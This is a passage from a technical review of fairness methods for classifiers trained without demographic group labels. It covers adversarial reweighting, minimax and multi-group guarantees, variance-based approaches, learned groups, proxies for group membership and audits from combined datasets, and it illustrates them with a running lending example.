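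An improvement in AUC does not show that a group's risk, the quantity that BPF controls, has fallen, because AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. Moving every probability halfway towards 0.5 would leave a model's AUC unchanged but could make its cross-entropy much worse.

The evidence on wrong labels is more favourable to ARL. Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of the labels in Adult and compared ARL with DRO, using a minimum group size of 0.2 for DRO. The two methods did about equally well for women until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which DRO's performance dropped substantially. ARL also suffered from wrong labels, since it cannot distinguish them from the learner's real mistakes.

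Peer reviewers of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), whose reports are on the paper's NeurIPS page, raised two doubts that its results leave open. One asked whether complex adversaries merely identify outliers, and whether this is why the linear adversary did best. Another was concerned that race was hard to identify in criminal justice data, even though prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased. If ARL misses race there, it may miss important groups in many other applications.

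### Subgroup fairness and multicalibration

ARL offers no guarantee for any particular group. More theoretical work provides guarantees by fixing the collection of groups in advance. The collection can be very large, but a person's features must determine whether they belong to each group.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, explain why a short list of protected groups is not enough. Suppose that half the population is blue and half green, that half of each colour are men, and that neither attribute is related to the true label. A classifier gives a positive decision only to blue men and green women. Its false positive rate, the share of truly negative people who get a positive decision, is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people. But the rate is 100% for blue men and zero for blue women. Kearns and colleagues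 call this fairness gerrymandering.

Their remedy, rich subgroup fairness, covers every group that some function in a chosen class can define from the protected attributes. For each group it requires

The gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of the population that is in the group and truly negative, must not exceed a chosen limit.

For blue men, the left side is 1/8 × 0.5, or about 0.06. The formula multiplies by group size, so it protects small groups less. If blue men made up only 1% of the population and the overall rate were still 50%, the same gap would give 0.0025, which a limit of 0.01 would allow.

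Training is again a game in which an auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, and the learner retrains to balance its error against the violations found so far. Kearns and colleagues ran it on four datasets with groups defined by linear rules. They found that it could reduce unfairness considerably with a mild loss of accuracy, and that classifiers trained to equalise rates for single attributes often remained substantially unfair to finer subgroups. They measured accuracy and unfairness on the training data, so the experiments do not show how well the protection holds for new people.

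Subgroup fairness does not solve the BPF problem. It requires the protected attributes, and it requires equal rates, which a designer can achieve by making some groups worse off. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) notes that as the collection of groups grows, trivial or deliberately worse predictions may become the only way to achieve parity.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this by requiring accurate probabilities instead of equal rates. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, distinguish it from a weaker condition called multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction in each group to be close to the group's true average. Multicalibration also requires this among group members who received the same prediction. For example, if a lender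 gives some renters under 30 a repayment probability of 0.8, about 80% of those renters should repay.

The true probabilities given the features satisfy both conditions for any collection of groups, so neither condition conflicts with accuracy. But neither protects groups that cannot be identified from the features. In the original lender example, everyone's answers look alike, so the only group a rule can define from the form is everyone. Giving everyone 0.8 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated, even though 90% of Blue applicants and only 60% of Red applicants repay.

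### Doing as well as the group's own best model

Multi-group agnostic learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalised, makes a promise about each group's risk. The designer chooses a collection G of groups, a class H of models to compare against, a minimum group size ρ, a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the learned classifier h must satisfy

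r_g(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of r_g(h′) + τ, for every group g in G with a share of at least ρ.

Every group must do nearly as well as it would under the model in H that is best for that group. The number of training cases needed must grow at most polynomially in 1/τ, 1/δ, 1/ρ and the logarithms of the numbers of models and groups.

The multi-group guarantee differs from minimax because it compares each group's risk with the lowest risk that any model in H achieves for that group. Suppose the lender's form did record who is Blue and who is Red, and let H contain the models that give everyone the same probability. The best of these models for Blue has a Brier risk of 0.18, and the best for Red has a risk of 0.48. A minimax classifier may leave Blue's risk anywhere up to 0.48. With a tolerance of zero, the multi-group guarantee requires risks of 0.18 for Blue and 0.48 for Red, so the lender must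 give Blue applicants a probability of 0.9 and Red applicants 0.6. The guarantee permits the large gap that results.

The lender's new classifier is not in H, since it gives different people different probabilities. Tosh and Hsu point out that going outside H will often be necessary. If the groups do not overlap, the lender can use each group's best model. Overlapping groups are harder, because a young renter may belong to two groups with different best models. One of Tosh and Hsu's algorithms handles this with a decision list, a chain of rules such as "if the applicant rents, use model 5; otherwise, if the applicant is under 30, use model 2".

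Decision lists are easy to read but need more data. In Tosh and Hsu's bound for them, halving the excess risk takes eight times as many cases, if group shares stay the same. They prove a better bound for a more complicated, randomised predictor, whose excess risk for group g is at most a constant times

√( log(|H| · |G|) / n_g ),

where |H| and |G| are the numbers of models and groups and n_g is the number of training cases in g. Halving this excess takes only four times as many cases. Going from a thousand groups to a million adds just 6.9 to the logarithm, so a designer can protect a very large collection at little cost.

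The same formula shows why the collection cannot include every possible group. A dataset of n cases has 2ⁿ subsets, and the logarithm of that number is about 0.69n. Even for a group that contains the whole dataset, the square root would then be at least 0.83. Such a bound is practically useless because the losses in this theory lie between 0 and 1. Limiting the collection to groups defined by simple rules makes it possible to learn about many groups at once.

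*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) proves the tightest known bounds on how much data this takes. Its main result assumes that H contains a perfect model for each group, though not necessarily one that is perfect for all of them. For any group chosen without looking at the training data, the expected share of the whole population that is in the group and gets a wrong decision is at most d/n. Here d is the VC dimension of H within the group, a measure of richness equal to the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 training cases, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have an expected error rate of at most 1%. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the limit would be 10%.

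The bound is looser if it must hold for all groups at once, including the one that turns out worst after training. Bergam and colleagues prove that the error can then shrink no faster than (log n)/n in general. The same distinction between a group fixed before training and one identified afterwards limits BPF's bound for new data. If the collection of groups is limited, covering a group chosen after training loosens the bound only logarithmically. Assuming a perfect model for every group is unrealistic in lending, where one applicant may repay and another with an identical form may not. Bergam and colleagues treat that noisier case separately.

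### The objections from Blind Pareto Fairness

Martinez and colleagues object that ARL gives the user no meaningful control over whom it protects. A policymaker can understand a minimum group size of 10%, but no one can tell in advance what group size corresponds to an adversary with two hidden layers of 512 units. The average of the adversary's outputs gives the share of the population in its group, but only after training. They add that ARL does not guarantee that the adversary has found the worst group it can represent. When they gave ARL a high-capacity adversary, the results in most cases moved close to those of the uniform classifier.

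That experiment shows why the adversary needs a limit, but it does not test the limit that Lahoti and colleagues recommend, because every adversary that Martinez and colleagues describe had at least one hidden layer of 256 units and none was linear. A designer can also combine both kinds of restriction, as in Rothblum and Yona's guarantee, which covers only groups that belong to G and have a share of at least ρ.

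The other objection, raised in the first section, is that a fully flexible model faces no conflict between groups defined by features alone, so protecting them changes nothing. This objection applies directly to multi-group learning, but not to ARL, because ARL's adversary also uses the label.

For multi-group learning, though, the lack of conflict is an advantage because it makes the guarantee possible. Rothblum and Yona show that, under mild conditions, the guarantee is achievable for a given loss exactly when the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and label probabilities. The Brier score has this property, but a loss that averages the false positive and false negative rates does not, because how much one mistake adds to that loss depends on how common each label is in the rest of the group. Martinez and colleagues consider the guarantee redundant because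 no describable group has to accept a higher loss for another's benefit.

A multi-group method would be redundant in practice only if ordinary training already found the best prediction for every set of features. Real models may be too limited for that. Rothblum and Yona describe two groups that each have an accurate linear classifier, although no single linear classifier is accurate for both. If one group is much smaller, ordinary training can settle on the classifier that suits the larger group. Flexible models may instead have seen too few cases from a small group to learn its pattern. In both situations, a multi-group method can lower a group's risk without having to raise anyone else's. It cannot favour Red over Blue when their forms look the same, which BPF attempts to do by letting groups depend on the label.

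### Impossibility results for regions of the input

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, appears to contradict the claim that feature-defined groups do not conflict. The paper defines groups as regions of the input and measures unfairness by the ratio k between the risk outside a region and the risk inside it. If even the best possible rule has some risk inside the region, then for k of at most 1, every rule satisfies

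average risk ≥ k × (lowest possible risk inside the region).

For k above 1, the right side is also multiplied by the share of the population outside the region.

In the example of the lender's informative question, applicants who answer no make up 40% of the population and have a lowest possible risk of 0.48. Those who answer yes make up the other 60% and have a lowest possible risk of 0.18, so the best classifier has an average risk of 0.30. Setting k to 1 forces the average up to at least 0.48. The lender could reach 0.48 by predicting a repayment probability of about 0.51 instead of 0.9 for people who answer yes, which would harm them without helping anyone else.

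The theorem therefore describes a conflict between equality and average risk, and does not contradict Martinez and colleagues' claim. Its proof relies on that claim, because it uses the fact that the best rule overall is also the best rule inside every region. Than goes further and concludes that when some cases are harder than others, one group's outcomes cannot improve without affecting another's. That does not follow, because a flexible model can change its predictions in one region without changing them in any other.

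A second theorem concerns noise-free problems with limited data. Than divides the input outside a region into at least twice as many cells as there are training cases and gives each cell a random label. At least half the cells never appear in the training data, so any learner can only guess there, and its expected error outside the region is at least 1/4. Than deduces that the expected ratio between the two risks is also at least 1/4 and presents this as unavoidable disparity, but a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality, also satisfies the bound. Learners that make no attempt at fairness also fail on this construction, so it does not support Than's further claim that strict fairness can require exponentially more data.

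The third theorem replaces the lowest possible risk inside the region with the lowest that any model in a given class can achieve. If the class fits some region badly, equality then requires a larger increase in risk, however much data the designer collects. This agrees with Rothblum and Yona's warning that the multi-group guarantee is only as good as the choice of G and H. A lender that wanted to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or fill H with models that all serve the group badly, and still meet the guarantee. Rothblum and Yona recommend scrutinising each choice separately.

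## Reducing disparity without lowering average performance

BPF protects its worst group but raises average risk. Supporters of a third position doubt that anyone can justify this trade-off without knowing who the groups are. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask how far a designer can narrow the gaps between groups while keeping the average performance of ordinary training. They also object that DRO and BPF need a minimum group size, which is itself information about the groups. Their method, VFair, uses only the features, the labels and the resulting losses.

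### Equal losses and equal risks

A designer who does not know which attribute will divide the population has to prepare for all of them. Groups have equal risk, or average loss, under every partition exactly when every case has the same loss. If every case has loss c, every group's average loss is also c, even if membership is fractional. If losses differ, separating the cases with above-average losses from the rest creates two groups with unequal risks.

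A perfect classifier gives everyone zero loss, but when outcomes are uncertain, only a uniform classifier can equalise losses, and it does so at a high level. If one of two applicants with identical forms repays and the other defaults, the lender can equalise their losses only by giving both a probability of 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.5. Everyone else must then have a loss of 0.5 too, even applicants who are certain to repay. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the spread of losses as far as they can without worsening the average, rather than requiring exact equality.

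Williamson and Menon (2019) had already proposed penalising spread in *Fairness risk measures*. Their method minimises the average risk plus λ times the deviation of the group risks, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It uses named groups, but if every case is treated as its own group, the deviation becomes the standard deviation of individual losses and no group labels are needed.

### What the spread guarantees for a group

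Wang and colleagues prove that the largest gap between two groups' risks is at most N√(N(N − 1)/2) times σ, where N is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation of the losses. With 1,000 cases, this multiplier is about 700,000, while a gap in Brier score can never exceed 2. They concede that the bound is not very tight. In practice, it adds almost nothing to the fact that equal losses mean equal risks.

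A much more useful bound already existed. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, show that for a group with a share a of the population,

|group risk − average risk| ≤ σ/√a.

The variance σ² is the average squared distance between a case's loss and the overall average loss. Replacing each group member's loss with the group's risk, and every other loss with the average for the remaining cases, cannot increase the variance. The group then contributes a × (gap)² to the variance, where a is the group's share of cases, so a × (gap)² cannot exceed σ².

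In the original lender example, ordinary training gives a loss of 0.08 to the 80% who repay and 1.28 to the 20% who default, so σ is 0.48. For Red applicants, who are a third of the total, the bound is 0.83 and the true gap is 0.24. For defaulters, the bound is 1.07 and the true gap is 0.96, so the bound is sometimes close to the true gap. For a group of 1%, the bound is 4.8, which is above the highest possible loss. VFair's user need not choose ρ, but group size still determines how much protection a given spread provides. Khani and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably estimate the largest gap over groups of every size from a finite sample, roughly because the sample can miss a very small group.

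In their experiments on recidivism, credit, income and crime data, however, a variance penalty could halve the variance of the losses with only a small increase in the average loss. VFair aims to avoid even that increase.

### The constrained objective

VFair's goal is to

minimise σ(h), subject to the average risk of h being at most δ.

The strictest δ is the lowest average risk any available classifier can achieve. A classifier that meets this limit is Pareto-efficient for every partition, for the same reason that a classifier produced by ordinary training is.

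However, the strict limit may leave VFair with only one option. In the lender example, only a repayment probability of 0.8 achieves the lowest average loss, 0.32, so VFair has to return the same result as ordinary training. This happens whenever BPF's convexity conditions hold, because only one classifier then has the lowest average loss. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, so several models may have the same average loss but different spreads, and VFair can choose among them.

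The lender can also reduce disparity by tolerating a slightly higher average risk. If it accepts an average of 0.34, it can lower the probability to 0.7, which cuts σ from 0.48 to 0.32. Red's risk falls from 0.56 to 0.50 and Blue's rises from 0.20 to 0.26. Even if the average stays exactly the same, lowering one group's risk raises the risk for the rest of the population.

### Stopping the fairness step from raising the average

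Searching through all the classifiers that meet the limit would be too expensive, so VFair builds the limit into each training step. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move for the quantity to rise fastest. If μ is the average loss, VFair moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

λ∇μ + ∇σ.

Where ∇σ points partly against ∇μ, reducing the spread would raise the average. VFair prevents this by making λ at least

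λ₁ = 1 − (∇μ · ∇σ)/‖∇μ‖².

This value cancels the part of ∇σ that lies along ∇μ and leaves one full copy of ∇μ. Suppose the model has two parameters, ∇μ is (1, 0) and ∇σ is (−2, 3). Adding them gives (−1, 3), and a step against that direction would raise the average loss. The formula gives λ₁ = 3 and a combined gradient of (1, 3). A step against this gradient lowers the average loss as fast as ordinary training does, and it also lowers the spread.

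Wang and colleagues treat the limit as met once ∇μ reaches zero, so they don't need to specify δ. The rule protects the average exactly only when steps are very small and gradients are accurate, but VFair estimates its gradients from small batches of data. The rule also requires a direction that changes the spread without changing the average. The lender with identical forms has only one number to adjust, so no such direction exists and the rule returns the lender to 0.8.

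### Another way of reweighting cases

Although VFair has no adversary, it also gives more weight to badly predicted cases. Writing out ∇σ shows that the combined gradient is the average over all cases of w_i∇ℓ_i, with

w_i = λ + (ℓ_i − μ)/σ.

The fraction is the case's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the average. If λ is too small, cases with low losses get negative weights, and the model learns to predict them worse. VFair prevents this by setting λ to the larger of λ₁ and λ₂ = μ/σ. When Wang and colleagues removed λ₂, training on the law school data collapsed towards a uniform classifier.

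When λ₂ is the larger limit, the weight simplifies to ℓ_i/σ, so each case counts in proportion to its loss. At a repayment probability of 0.8, a defaulter would count 16 times as much as an applicant who repays. BPF caps every weight at 1, but VFair has no cap, so a mislabeled case with a very high loss can get a very high weight. Wang and colleagues suggest that their choice of λ stops the model from concentrating on outliers. A large λ does make the weights more even, but the two limits only set a minimum for λ.

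They also argue that VFair serves the worst-off better than methods designed for that purpose, because if two classifiers have the same average loss and one has higher losses among its best-served cases, it must have lower losses among the others. This holds when the averages are equal, but BPF can serve the worst-off better by letting the average rise. In the lender example, the worst-off half of applicants have a risk of 0.56 under VFair and 0.48 under BPF. The disagreement is therefore about whether that gain is worth raising the average risk from 0.32 to 0.40.

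VFair takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced group gaps significantly in regression but rarely did so in classification.

### Learning the groups and giving each its own classifier

VFair trains one classifier for everyone, but a designer can also avoid conflict between groups by training several. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, give an example with two groups of about 600 people, in which the features predict the label in opposite ways. Separate classifiers have a 33% error rate for each group. A single classifier that ignores the group fits the slightly larger one and misclassifies 67% of the other. Forcing it to be equally accurate for both gives each a 50% error rate.

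Ustun and colleagues require the separate classifiers for each group to meet two conditions. Rationality means that no group has a higher error rate with its own classifier than with a shared classifier trained on everyone. Envy-freeness means that no group would have a lower error rate with another group's classifier. Their method needs group labels.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop that requirement by learning the groups too. A group classifier reads a person's features and assigns the person to one of K groups, each with its own classifier. If R_k is the error rate in learned group k, h_k that group's classifier and h₀ the shared one, the two conditions become

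R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀) and R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every group k and every other classifier h_j.

Ustun and colleagues applied the conditions to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes could define, so that good average results for a large group could not hide harm to a smaller group within it. Cai and colleagues apply them only to the groups that their method creates. This is a large concession because women, for example, have no guarantee if they are spread across several learned groups.

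The method trains the group classifier and the K decision classifiers together by gradient steps. Its objective adds up how much lower each group's error rate is under its own classifier than under the alternatives. After a simplification, the objective increases when a person's own classifier is correct and when the others make mistakes. With two groups, a mistake by a person's own classifier lowers the objective three times as much as a mistake by the other classifier raises it. The method can therefore reduce envy partly by making the alternatives worse. It also tended to put most people in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for uneven group sizes.

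### The comparison with the true groups

Cai and colleagues present a theorem that compares learned groups with groups defined by the true attribute:

objective with true groups − objective with learned groups ≤ 3 × discrepancy.

Two classifiers may disagree at different rates in a learned group and in the matching true group. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs of available classifiers and all groups. The theorem assumes that some classifier has the same error rate in each learned group and its true counterpart. Cai and colleagues conclude that if the discrepancy is zero, the learned groups are at least as good as the true ones.

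The theorem is false as stated, because the discrepancy does not depend on the labels. Suppose a form has three unrelated yes-or-no questions. Everyone in the first true group answers yes to the third question and repays, and everyone in the second answers no and defaults. The group classifier can use only the first question. The decision classifiers can approve everyone, refuse everyone or follow the second question. Any two decision classifiers disagree equally often in the learned and the true groups, so the discrepancy is zero, and following the second question gives an error rate of 50% in every group, as the theorem requires. But approving everyone in the first true group and refusing everyone in the second produces no errors, while every available classifier is wrong half the time in both learned groups. The objective is 1 for the true groups and 0 for the learned ones.

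The method can still do as well as one that uses the protected attribute if the learned groups match the true ones exactly. But training does not ensure that they match, because the method does not have access to the attribute.

### Results on five datasets

Cai and colleagues tested two learned groups on five datasets and compared them with a split by one recorded attribute (race, sex or age) and with a single shared classifier. They count a person as harmed only if the person's own classifier was wrong and another would have been right, so someone whom every classifier gets wrong counts as unharmed.

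| Dataset and outcome | Unharmed, learned groups | Unharmed, split by attribute | Accuracy, learned groups | Accuracy, split by attribute | Accuracy, shared classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 90.7% | 91.6% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Arrest, reoffending | 85.7% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| Violent, violent reoffending | 91.7% | 91.1% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| German, credit risk | 90.6% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
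| Bank, opening a deposit | 97.7% | 93.4% | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

(For Arrest, the shared classifier's figure comes from a separate set of runs.)

Learned groups had the highest accuracy on all five datasets. The split by attribute is a weak baseline, though, because it was less accurate than the shared classifier on every dataset. Every decision classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, but the group classifier was a neural network with 100 hidden units. This added flexibility alone could explain the gain over the shared classifier. Grouping people with a standard clustering algorithm, which is not designed to prevent harm, reached 82.9% accuracy on Adult. A shared neural network would have been a fairer comparison.

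The gain on Violent is also smaller than the discrepancy between two tables of results, the second of which lists an accuracy of 83.2% for the same method with the same number of groups. Cai and colleagues also report that accuracy gaps between groups shrank by 3 to 10 points on three datasets, but do not specify whether the groups were named or learned.

### Three meanings of "no harm"

These methods are all meant to avoid harm, but they define it differently. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, look for the Pareto-efficient classifier with the smallest gap between group risks. They call this avoiding "unnecessary harm", because a group may lose only where its loss is needed to narrow the gap. VFair is meant only to avoid lowering average performance. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*,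 require that no named group do worse than under a shared model. They use group labels to train a model for each group, and keep the shared model for any group where it does better on validation data. This requirement can always be met, since the designer can keep the shared model for everyone.

If the lender approves everyone, it is wrong about the 10% of Blue applicants and 40% of Red applicants who default. A longer form makes four other classifiers available, and the table gives their error rates.

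| Classifier | Blue | Red | Average | Pareto-efficient? | Average no higher than now? | Neither group worse than now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone (now) | 10% | 40% | 20% | No | – | – |
| A | 4% | 46% | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 25% | 25% | 25% | Yes | No | No |
| C | 9% | 36% | 18% | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8% | 32% | 16% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If no group's error rate rises, the average error rate cannot rise, so the third meaning implies the second. The reverse is not true, because classifier A lowers the average while raising Red's error rate. A could also pass the test that Cai and colleagues use for rationality. If each learned group were two thirds Blue and one third Red, and Blue and Red had the error rates in the table within each group, A would lower the error rate in both learned groups from 20% to 18% while raising Red's from 40% to 46%.

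Classifier C passes both comparisons with the status quo, even though D is better for both groups. Such comparisons are easy to pass when the status quo is poor. Pareto efficiency does not depend on the status quo, so it rules out C, but it allows B, which more than doubles Blue's error rate.

The difference can be large on real data. Martinez and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using eight groups defined by age, race and whether the patient died. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 89.5% of patients correctly, but identified no more than a third of those who died in any group. Their model identified at least 72% of those who died in every group. Accuracy for survivors fell from at least 97% in every group to between 71% and 83%, and overall accuracy fell to 75.7%. Martinez and colleagues count this as avoiding unnecessary harm, but it fails both VFair's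 test and that of Tan and colleagues.

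## Collecting or estimating group membership

The fourth position holds that unfairness to a social group cannot be detected or corrected without some information about who belongs to the group. For example, nobody can check whether a named group has done worse under a new classifier without knowing who its members are.

In the original lender example, everyone's answers look alike, and a fifth of all applicants default. If Blue applicants repay 90% of the time and Red applicants 60%, ordinary training gives Red a risk of 0.56 and Blue a risk of 0.20. If both groups repay 80% of the time, both have a risk of 0.32. The lender's records look the same in the two cases, so any method that uses only features and labels returns the same classifier. A blind method can guarantee that no group making up a third of the applicants has a risk above 0.80, but it cannot show whether Red's risk is 0.56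 or 0.32.

Researchers who develop methods that train without group labels still use those labels when testing the methods, as Lahoti and colleagues did when they scored their results by race and sex.

### Group labels in training but not in use

Minimax Pareto Fairness, the predecessor of BPF, needs group labels only during training. Since efficient classifiers minimise weighted sums of the group risks, Martinez and colleagues only have to find the weight μ_a for each group a that makes the largest risk as small as possible. For given weights, the best prediction for a person with features x is

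h(x) = Σ μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ μ_a p(x|a),

where both sums run over the groups. This is an average of the groups' true label probabilities. A group counts for more if it has a higher weight or if the features x are more common among its members. The group of the person in question does not appear in the formula, so a lender can use the classifier without asking applicants who they are.

With two groups, a designer could simply try many weights. With eight, there are too many combinations, so Martinez and colleagues propose a search that works as follows:

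1. Train a classifier with the current weights and measure each group's risk.
2. Pick out the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest maximum risk found so far.
3. Move the weights part of the way towards those groups, sharing the added weight equally among them.
4. Take shorter steps for as long as the maximum risk fails to improve, and longer ones again once it does.
5. Repeat, and keep the classifier with the lowest maximum risk.

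The table shows the steps of the search when a lender's Red applicants repay only 40% of the time. The minimax prediction is then 0.5, which gives both groups a risk of 0.50 and requires a weight of 0.8 on Red. The first step covers half the distance. If it fails, the next step covers a third, then a quarter after another failure. An improvement resets the step to one half.

| Round | Weight of Red | Prediction | Risk of Blue | Risk of Red |
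|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

In round 2, Blue becomes the worse-off group. The step back towards Blue is too long, and the search takes two more rounds to improve on its earlier result.

Martinez and colleagues tested the method on the intensive-care data described in the previous section. With ordinary training, the model classified only 19.0% of the worst-off group correctly. Sampling every group equally often raised this to 66.8%, and minimax training raised it to 72.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.5% with ordinary training to 79.4% with equal sampling and 76.2% with minimax training.

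Much of that gain probably comes from including death, a rare outcome, in the definition of the groups. When the groups were men and women in the Adult income data, there was almost no trade-off between them, so having group labels helped little. With logistic regression, accuracy for men, the worse-off group, rose from 80.5% to 81.0%, about as much as the results varied between random splits of the data.

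Diana and colleagues solve the minimax problem as a repeated game like BPF's, except that their adversary weights a short list of named groups instead of individual cases. In each round, the adversary multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's error, and the learner retrains. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds. A second algorithm minimises average error subject to a cap on every group's error, so a designer can stop short of full minimax. For instance, capping each group's Brier risk at 0.50 would lead the original lender to the compromise prediction of 0.7 from the previous section.

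### Estimating membership from proxies

Institutions without group labels often guess them from proxies, as LinkedIn does with surnames and places of residence. In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographics, Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can make a model look more or less biased than it is, depending on the kind of mistakes the proxy makes.

Suppose first that a proxy assigns 80% of each group correctly and that its mistakes are unrelated to repayment. A third of the applicants it labels Red are then actually Blue, and a ninth of those it labels Blue are actually Red. This mixing makes the groups look more alike, so under ordinary training the measured risks are 0.44 and 0.24, a gap of 0.20, when the true gap is 0.36.

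A proxy based on neighbourhood might make fewer mistakes but worse ones. Suppose it mislabels only 20 of 300 applicants: 10 Blue applicants who live in poor, mostly Red areas and default, and 10 Red applicants who live in prosperous areas and repay. It is right 93% of the time, but half the people it labels as Red go on to default, and the measured gap is 0.54.

The same mistakes affect training. The table shows what happens if the lender applies minimax training to each set of labels.

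| Labels | Correct | Measured gap before | Minimax prediction | True risk of Red | True risk of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 100% | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Proxy with unrelated mistakes | 80% | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Neighbourhood proxy | 93% | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the less accurate proxy, the lender achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in Red's risk. The more accurate proxy does no better for Red and nearly doubles Blue's risk, because it leads the lender to choose the uniform classifier. Accuracy alone is therefore a bad guide to choosing a proxy.

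In *Weak proxies are sufficient and preferable for fairness with missing sensitive attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) agree that taking a proxy at face value can mislead. But they argue that a designer can correct the result by estimating how often the proxy is wrong, and that three suitable proxies make this possible without any true group labels.

A simplified case shows why three are enough. Suppose each proxy is equally accurate for both groups and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Two proxies with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

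a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

One agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies, but three proxies give three agreement rates, which are enough to solve for their three accuracies. If every pair agrees 68% of the time and the proxies are better than guessing, each must be 80% accurate. The lender can then calculate the true figures from the measured ones. If a proxy with that accuracy labels 40% of applicants Red, a third of them are Red, and measured risks of 0.44 and 0.24 imply true risks of 0.56 and 0.20.

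On this view, weak proxies are preferable because they reveal less about each individual. The approach is weakest in assuming that the proxies err independently. Surname, first name and neighbourhood can all mislead about the same person, such as someone whose family has assimilated into another group, and the proxies then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. The errors must also be unrelated to the loss, which is far from true of the neighbourhood proxy. Otherwise, the lender must estimate error rates separately for people who repay and people who default.

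### Labelled samples and trusted third parties

A more direct method is to ask some applicants which group they belong to. Measuring a gap takes relatively few answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants answer truthfully, about 333 of them will be Red, and the lender can estimate the true gap of 0.36 to within about 0.07 with 95% confidence. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the same survey would include only about ten members. If their losses varied as much as those of Red applicants, the margin of error on the group's own risk would be about 0.36.

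This calculation assumes a random sample in which everybody answers. In practice people choose whether to reply, and Wang and colleagues note that some withhold their sex when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. If the people worst served are also the least willing to answer, a larger survey will make the estimate more precise but won't remove its bias.

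Training a fair classifier requires more group labels than measuring fairness does. Some methods in Wang and colleagues' survey train a second classifier on the labelled people to predict everyone else's group. Several of these account for the second classifier's confidence, and one chooses whose labels to acquire next. The predicted labels are still proxies, but the designer can use the labelled sample to measure their errors directly, including whether the errors are related to the outcome.

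People may also be more willing to give sensitive information to someone other than the lender. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed that a trusted third party could hold the protected attributes while the institution keeps the rest of the data. The third party could then report disparities or help train a fairer model without revealing those attributes to the institution. However, it would need access to the institution's data. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs because privacy rules stop institutions from releasing their records, and that this has hampered audit laws such as New York City's for hiring software.

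### Bounds from combined datasets

Ramineni and colleagues study what an auditor can conclude when no single dataset contains all the relevant variables. For example, a bank might record its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census records occupation and ethnicity. Neither source records savings and ethnicity together, but because both record occupation, they limit the possible joint distributions of savings and ethnicity.

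In a hypothetical example, a bank has 300 applicants, half in manual work and half in offices. It approves everyone who has savings, which means 60 of the 150 manual workers and 120 of the 150 office workers. According to the census, 75 of the manual workers and 25 of the office workers are Red, and the rest are Blue. At one extreme, none of the savers is Red, and the approval rate is 0% for Red and 90% for Blue. At the other, 60 Red manual workers and all 25 Red office workers have savings, and the rate is 85% for Red and 47.5% for Blue. The true rates could lie anywhere between these extremes, so the auditor cannot tell which group the bank favours.

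To get a single figure, the auditor has to make an assumption, such as that savings are unrelated to ethnicity within each occupation. This gives approval rates of 50% for Red and 65% for Blue. The better occupation predicts the decision, the less the assumption matters. If the bank approved all office workers and no manual workers, the two datasets would determine the rates exactly, at 25% for Red and 62.5% for Blue.

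In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the bounds always contained the true difference in approval rates, but they were 0.57 wide on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ramineni and colleagues emphasise that the average of all the possible values was almost unbiased, with a mean error of −0.002. This is less impressive than it sounds, because errors in one group's favour will cancel errors in the other's if a simulation treats the two groups alike. The standard deviation of 0.15 is more informative, and it is large compared with many of the disparities an auditor would want to detect.

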